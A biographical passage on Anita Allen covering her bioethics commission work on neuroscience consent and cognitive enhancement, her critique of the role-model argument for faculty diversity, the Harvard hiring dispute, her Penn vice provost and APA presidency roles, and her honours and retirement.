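In April 2013 Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, a $100 million brain research programme, and asked the commission to examine its ethical implications. The commission responded in two volumes called *Gray Matters*. In the first, from May 2014, it urged scientists to build ethics into their research from the start. In the second, from March 2015, it made 14 recommendations on cognitive enhancement, consent and the use of brain science in court. The commission warned lawyers and judges against relying too heavily on neuroscientific evidence, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Bioethics Commission Chaired by Penn's Gutmann Focuses on Critical Neuroscience Issues*.

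The commission's advice on consent had the clearest practical effect. Alzheimer's research needs people who have the disease, but some of them cannot understand a study well enough to consent. Federal rules let a "legally authorized representative" give permission instead. Most states let a spouse or parent make medical decisions for such a patient, but few had extended that authority to research. Scientists who feared breaking the rules therefore tended to leave these patients out, which slowed the search for treatments.

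The commission recommended that researchers include such patients, with extra safeguards, and that regulators specify who could act for them. Borah, Strand and Chillag (2016), in *Advancing Ethical Neuroscience Research*, reported that regulators cited this work when they proposed a change to the Common Rule, the main federal regulation protecting research participants. Strand and Chillag had worked on the commission's staff, so they were not neutral, but all three writers correctly predicted that the change would go through. Under the final rule, published in January 2017, institutions may follow their ordinary practice for medical consent where no law covers consent to research.

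### Allen on cognitive enhancement

Allen also wrote under her own name about another part of *Gray Matters*, on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other interventions to improve the mental performance of healthy people. She had touched on related questions in a 2008 essay in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, in which she asked whether people's consciences were keeping up with biotechnology. In 2015 she and Strand published "Cognitive Enhancement and Beyond" in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* to explain the commission's findings to scientists. The article is evidence of what Allen was willing to defend in public, although its recommendations were the whole commission's.

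Allen and Strand began by noting that the evidence was weak. Newspapers were describing an epidemic, but nobody knew how common enhancement was or how well it worked. The Hastings Center's *Federal Recommendations on Use of Cognitive Enhancers* shows that the commission had used widely differing figures. In a poll by the journal *Nature*, one in five respondents had taken drugs such as Ritalin for non-medical purposes, but they were readers who had chosen to answer an online questionnaire. In a national survey, 6.2 per cent of college students aged 18 to 22 had used Adderall to concentrate.

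The commission treated enhancement as one kind of "neural modification", a category broad enough to include sleep and diet, and held that changing the brain is neither right nor wrong in itself. It made five main recommendations:

- Give priority to simple ways of keeping the brain healthy.
- Give priority to research on treating neurological disorders.
- Study how common newer enhancers are, and their benefits and risks.
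- Make sure that access to any safe and effective enhancer is fair.
- Have professional bodies write guidance for doctors, employers, parents and teachers.

In Live Science's *Are Smart Pills & Brain Zapping Risky?*, Gutmann said there was "no bright line to be drawn here", but the commission advised doctors not to prescribe unproven enhancers to children and adolescents without a neurological disorder.

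The recommendation on fair access faces a serious difficulty, because much of the appeal of enhancement is doing better than other people. Suppose a drug helps one applicant get into medical school. If every applicant takes it, they all run its risks, but the school still has the same number of places. Anyone who declined the drug would be at a disadvantage, so equal access could increase the pressure to take it. Studies of its effects on individual users would not measure that pressure. Racine, Sattler and Boehlen (2021), in *Cognitive enhancement*, later called for research on social and psychological effects such as burnout and stigma, and stressed the health of non-users as well as users.

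Allen and Strand can partly answer this objection. Some benefits of enhancement are not competitive, because a more alert surgeon is better for patients whatever other surgeons take. The commission also cited limited evidence that some enhancers might most help the people with the greatest need, in which case fair access could narrow gaps in performance. Neither point helps much with examinations and hiring, where people compete for a fixed number of places. In those cases, a school or employer might do better to forbid a drug than to distribute it fairly.

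### All of Us and honours in medicine

From 2016 to 2018 Allen served on the institutional review board of All of Us, a federal programme that aimed to collect health records, DNA samples and other data from at least a million people in the United States. A review board examines a study's plans before it recruits anyone, and can require changes or refuse approval. Allen therefore had a say over an actual project, which she had not had on the presidential commission. The programme raised many of the questions in the commission's 2012 genome report. In 2016 and 2017 she also served on a commission that examined how the American Psychological Association handled ethics, after an independent inquiry found that some of the association's officials had colluded with the Defense Department over interrogation policy.

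The National Academy of Medicine elected Allen in 2016 and inducted her in 2017. She had worked for it on women in clinical studies more than twenty years earlier, when it was called the Institute of Medicine. Members choose new members for their professional achievement and expect them to volunteer for the academy's advisory work. The academy reserves at least a quarter of its places for people from outside the health professions, such as lawyers and philosophers. In 2022 the Hastings Center gave Allen its Founders' Award for service to bioethics.

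## Leadership at Penn and in the philosophy profession

Allen also wrote about who gets into a profession and what reasons its members should give for admitting newcomers. She first took up these questions in the early 1990s, when Harvard Law School had never given a woman of colour a permanent post. She later had some influence over these matters as an administrator at Penn and an officer of the American Philosophical Association (APA).

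### The role-model argument

Allen's criticism focused mainly on the role-model argument, which holds that universities should hire members of a group because students from that group need examples to follow. In "The Role Model Argument and Faculty Diversity", she attributed the argument's popularity to the widespread belief that young people do their best work when they have someone to emulate. She did not reject that belief, but she thought it was a poor reason to hire Black women.

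She distinguished three meanings of "role model". An ethical template is a teacher whose conduct shows students how a teacher ought to behave. A symbol is a teacher whose success shows students from her group what they might achieve, and a nurturer gives those students support suited to their needs. Teachers of any race can be ethical templates, so the need for templates is no reason to hire Black women in particular. Race may well matter to being a symbol or a nurturer, but a Black woman could be either without being a good scholar.

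Allen thought this omission did damage. Addis's 1996 law review article *Role Models and the Politics of Recognition* quotes her complaints from "On Being a Role Model" (1990–91) that the argument misdescribes what Black women contribute, encourages people to infer that they are inferior intellectuals, and implies that white teachers have no part in meeting Black students' needs. She wrote that "while it trumpets our necessity, it whispers our inferiority".

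Allen was objecting to what people would infer from the role-model argument. The argument itself does not imply that anyone is inferior, since a university may hire an excellent scholar who is also an example to students. But if a law school explains a white man's appointment by his scholarship and a Black woman's by her effect on students, colleagues will doubt her scholarship. Evidence that Black students do better with Black teachers would not remove that doubt.

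The role-model argument had also failed in court. A school board in Jackson, Michigan, had agreed to protect minority teachers from layoffs, and a trial judge upheld the agreement partly because those teachers were role models. The Supreme Court reversed the result in *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986). Justice Lewis Powell pointed out that a school with few Black students could use the same theory to justify having few Black teachers.

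Other minority legal scholars shared Allen's doubts. In *Affirmative Action as a Majoritarian Device* (1991), Richard Delgado advised them not to serve as role models at all. Lani Guinier preferred the word "mentor" because she thought the term "role model" diminished what such teachers contribute. Addis agreed that the term can distract from unequal institutions, but wanted to keep it in a revised form, as a way for society to recognise groups it has marginalised.

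The argument is still in use. The psychologist Shariff (2025) sorted the common reasons for seeking diversity in faculty hiring into five groups, one of which is role-modelling.

### The dispute at Harvard

"On Being a Role Model" appeared in a symposium by Black women law professors. According to Addis, the symposium responded to events at Harvard Law School, where Allen was a visiting professor in 1990–91. Lee (2011), in *The Griswold 9 and Student Activism for Faculty Diversity*, records that the school had 66 tenured and tenure-track professors in the autumn of 1990: 56 white men, 5 white women and 5 Black men. In the spring of that year, Derrick Bell, the school's first tenured Black professor, had announced that he would take unpaid leave until it hired a woman of colour.

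Students objected to a rule that delayed any permanent offer to a visiting professor until at least a year after the visit. Dean Robert Clark defended it as a way to spare visitors undue pressure while they were on campus. In 1992, however, the faculty offered tenure to four white men, two of whom were visiting at the time. Leland reported in *The Harvard Crimson* article *Law School Hiring Debate Continues* that the protesters said the school had used the rule a year earlier to deny tenure to two visiting Black women. Clark replied that the appointments committee had dropped the rule the previous spring and had applied it evenhandedly.

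Leland named neither woman. Allen was probably one of them, since she was visiting that year and the school was considering her for a permanent post, but it is unclear whether the rule was the reason she received no offer.

In November 1990 the students sued Harvard for discrimination in hiring. They relied partly on the argument Allen distrusted, complaining that they had no access to role models. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in 1992 that they had no standing to sue, partly because the law against employment discrimination did not cover the kind of injury they claimed.

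Clark described the four men as a "politically balanced package", chosen to satisfy rival factions in the faculty. His remark supports Allen's complaint about double standards, because it shows that the school did not choose white men on scholarship alone either. Bell lost his professorship in 1992 for staying away. According to Harvard Law School, Guinier became its first tenured Black woman in 1998. She moved there from Penn, where Allen arrived the same year.

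### Affirmative action and its beneficiaries

Allen had benefited from affirmative action through the Ford fellowship that paid for most of her doctorate. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2007 that colleagues had suggested she owed her place in philosophy to such preferences alone. One of her Michigan professors told her, in crude terms, that she was almost certain to get a job. She was not offended at the time and found the prediction reassuring.

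Philosophers had argued since the 1970s about whether federal hiring goals amounted to racial preferences and whether such preferences were wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*. Critics said affirmative action was unfair, divided the public and stigmatised its beneficiaries. In a 2011 essay, "Was I Entitled or Should I Apologize?", Allen asked what those beneficiaries should think of their own success if the country came to agree that the policy had been a mistake.

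There is a good case that they would owe no apology, because a student who accepts a fellowship under its published rules has done nothing wrong, even if the rules were unwise. The case is stronger for Allen, because her fellowship partly made up for departments' reluctance to fund minority students. Her question became more pressing in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

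### Race and sex in philosophy

Allen has described her treatment in philosophy in several interviews. In 2007 she said that white male professors had often made advances to her when she was applying for jobs, so she could not tell whether their interest in her was professional.

She gave the philosopher George Yancy (2018) more detail in a New York Times interview published as she was about to take office in the APA. She said that Richard Brandt, her dissertation supervisor, once lifted her chin and said she looked like a maid his family had employed. In the early 1980s police in Washington stopped her while she was walking with a white male philosopher, taking her for a prostitute and him for her client. In October 2017, she said, a senior philosopher she did not name sent her a sexually explicit message after she criticised his draft article. She told him why it was offensive and broke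 off contact. She was a vice provost by then, and she concluded that younger women must be facing serious harassment. This is plausible, since a student has less power to object, but her experience cannot show how common such harassment is.

She also told Yancy that of an estimated 10,000 philosophers with doctorates in the United States, about 125 were Black, or just over 1 per cent, and 38 of those were women. About twenty-five years earlier, when Allen and Adrian Piper tried to invite every Black woman with a philosophy doctorate to join an association, they had found about eight.

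Allen became somewhat more hopeful over the years. In 2007 she declined to recommend the field to Black women, shortly before giving the keynote speech at the first meeting of the Collegium of Black Women Philosophers, which Kathryn Sophia Belle had founded. In 2018 she cited the Collegium as a sign that the discipline had changed. She would now tell a young woman that philosophy was very hard for Black women but that she was strong enough for it, and that other careers might suit her as well or better. Allen thought philosophy should have to make its case to Black women, who too often assumed that they had to prove themselves worthy of it.

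Allen wanted departments to advertise jobs in the fields where philosophers of colour specialise, and to teach more of their work. When a Black student asked Allen, then a graduate student, why she did not teach Black philosophy, she replied that philosophy dealt with universal themes. She later created a Penn course called "African-American Philosophy Since 1960".

This proposal gives departments a scholarly reason to hire people, so it avoids the main fault Allen found in the role-model argument. It would help Black philosophers less if they work on other subjects, as she mostly did for thirty years.

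Allen never denied that examples can inspire people. *Angela Davis, Philosophy, and Me*, a 2020 event notice from The Philosopher, credits Davis, the radical philosopher and activist, with directly encouraging and inspiring Allen's career. As a student, Allen had not read Davis, but she knew of her and thought other universities might want an Angela Davis of their own, so Davis was already a symbol in Allen's sense.

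### Deputy dean and vice provost

According to her CV, Allen was Deputy Dean for Faculty Affairs at Penn's law school from July 2009 to June 2011. She also served on the school's committees for appointments and for tenure and promotions, and was its affirmative action officer. She had this experience of hiring and promotion when she succeeded the historian Lynn Hollen Lees as Vice Provost for Faculty in July 2013.

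The vice provost handles faculty appointments, promotions and policies. The office also oversees recruitment, including the Action Plan for Faculty Diversity and Excellence, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *University appoints new vice provost for faculty*. Penn adopted the plan in 2011 to increase the number of women and minority professors, and committed $100 million to it over five years.

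Allen's appointment came during an argument about diversity in Penn's leadership. Earlier in 2013, senior members of the Africana studies faculty had accused the university's president, Amy Gutmann, of not applying her commitment to diversity to her own administration. The newspaper then found that only two of 31 senior administrators were from minority groups. Camille Charles, one of the critics, was delighted by the appointment. Another, Kenneth Shropshire, welcomed it but said it would be even better news when Penn appointed a dean of colour.

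In these circumstances people could easily have seen Allen as a symbol, much as she had warned in 1990. Gutmann, however, said she chose Allen for her scholarship across law and the liberal arts and her work on the Bioethics Commission.

Vice provosts influence hiring mostly through other people, because departments search for candidates and deans control much of the money. The central administration can set rules, offer funds and question a decision. Allen also tried to improve how deans and departments used their judgement. She told the Plato's Academy Centre, a Greek non-profit, that she had designed and led workshops on using discretion ethically for Penn's deans, department chairs and heads of centres. She taught them by asking questions, as she did in her law classes, which suited the subject because written rules cannot settle every choice between two qualified candidates.

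Allen held the post until 2020. Changes in the makeup of Penn's faculty during those seven years cannot be credited to her alone. The Action Plan was two years old when she took over, and Penn could hire only from the candidates that universities everywhere had trained. Tenured professors stay for decades, so even a large change in hiring alters the whole faculty slowly. Isolating her influence would require comparing Penn with similar universities over the same period, and even then her work would be hard to separate from that of the president, the provost and the deans.

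Besides her work on hiring, she chaired the provost's advisory council on the arts and co-chaired a committee of senior executives on privacy and security, where her expertise in privacy was useful.

### President of the APA's Eastern Division

The APA has three regional divisions, Eastern, Central and Pacific, each with its own president. Allen was vice president of the Eastern Division in 2017–18 and president in 2018–19. Yancy described her as the first Black woman to lead it. A speaker biography from the ChIPs Network, an organisation for women in technology and law, calls her the first African American woman to serve as president of any APA division. That may well be right, but it is less certain than Yancy's claim because it also requires that no Black woman had led the Central or Pacific Division before her.

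Allen told Yancy that she wanted "a more inclusive, self-aware and publicly engaged profession". She hoped that the programmes of the annual meetings would reflect the changing membership and newer fields. She also supported summer institutes for students from underrepresented groups, and planned to mentor at a workshop for women in graduate school. On harassment, she wanted senior academics to talk openly about their own degrading experiences and to push for safer policies. She cited the APA's recent ban on job interviews in hotel bedrooms at its meetings as the kind of change that was overdue. Her one-year term gave her little time to pursue these goals, and some of the work she praised had begun before it.

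She used her presidential address, which she gave in New York in January 2019, to argue that philosophers should do more work on privacy. In the abstract of *The Philosophy of Privacy and Digital Life* (2019), she wrote that the field had produced books, anthologies and many papers, but that philosophers had scarcely attempted a comprehensive theory. Many theorists were looking for definitions that would help businesses or regulators. Allen thought a full philosophy of privacy should also explain:

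- what privacy means, and what values and purposes it serves;
- the politics of privacy;
- how people who depend on digital technology can live well, even where they have less privacy than an ideal theory would recommend.

She wanted philosophers to learn from computer science, psychology, sociology, economics and law as they did this. The plan addresses one of her old complaints about the discipline, that it had too little contact with the world. It is also very broad, and a theory that covers the meaning, value and politics of privacy might turn out to be several theories on the same subject. Allen described what a comprehensive philosophy would contain but did not try to supply one in the address.

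The American Philosophical Association (APA) published the text of Allen's Eastern Division presidential address in its proceedings, according to *Philosophy of Privacy and Digital Life* (Allen, 2019). Penn's online repository wrongly places it in the proceedings of the American Philosophical Society, a separate body. The APA posted a recording in 2025 as *2019 Eastern Division Presidential Address*.

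In 2021 the APA gave Allen its Philip L. Quinn Prize, for service to philosophy and philosophers.

### Academies, honorary degrees and retirement

Allen is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts influential summaries of American law. She was elected to the National Academy of Medicine in 2016 and joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2019. In 2022 she was elected to the American Philosophical Society, a learned society in Philadelphia with members from all fields. Penn's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, where she was an affiliated professor, announced the election in *Anita Allen elected to the American Philosophical Society*. She received honorary doctorates from Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2019 and from the College of Wooster in Ohio in 2021.

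On 25 April 2025 Penn's law school held a day-long conference in Allen's honour. According to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Breaking Boundaries, Advancing Rights* (2025), it brought together scholars she had mentored, others influenced by her work, and colleagues who had built on it in bioethics, legal theory and the philosophy of race. Eleven days later, Penn's associations of senior and emeritus faculty held a reception for the year's retiring professors. PASEF's *2025 Newly Retired & Emeritus Faculty Program and Reception* (2025) lists her among the 2024–25 honourees and describes her as an award-winning teacher and mentor.

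Sources differ on her current titles. Penn LDI lists her as Henry R. Silverman Professor Emeritus at the law school and Professor Emeritus of philosophy in the School of Arts and Sciences. The Future of Privacy Forum called her both "Professor of Law" and "Emeritus" when it announced her 2026 award. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Anita LaFrance Allen* still gives the Silverman title without "emeritus", probably because the academy has not updated the page since she retired. Penn LDI is the most reliable source because it is part of her own university and its listing agrees with the retirement programme.
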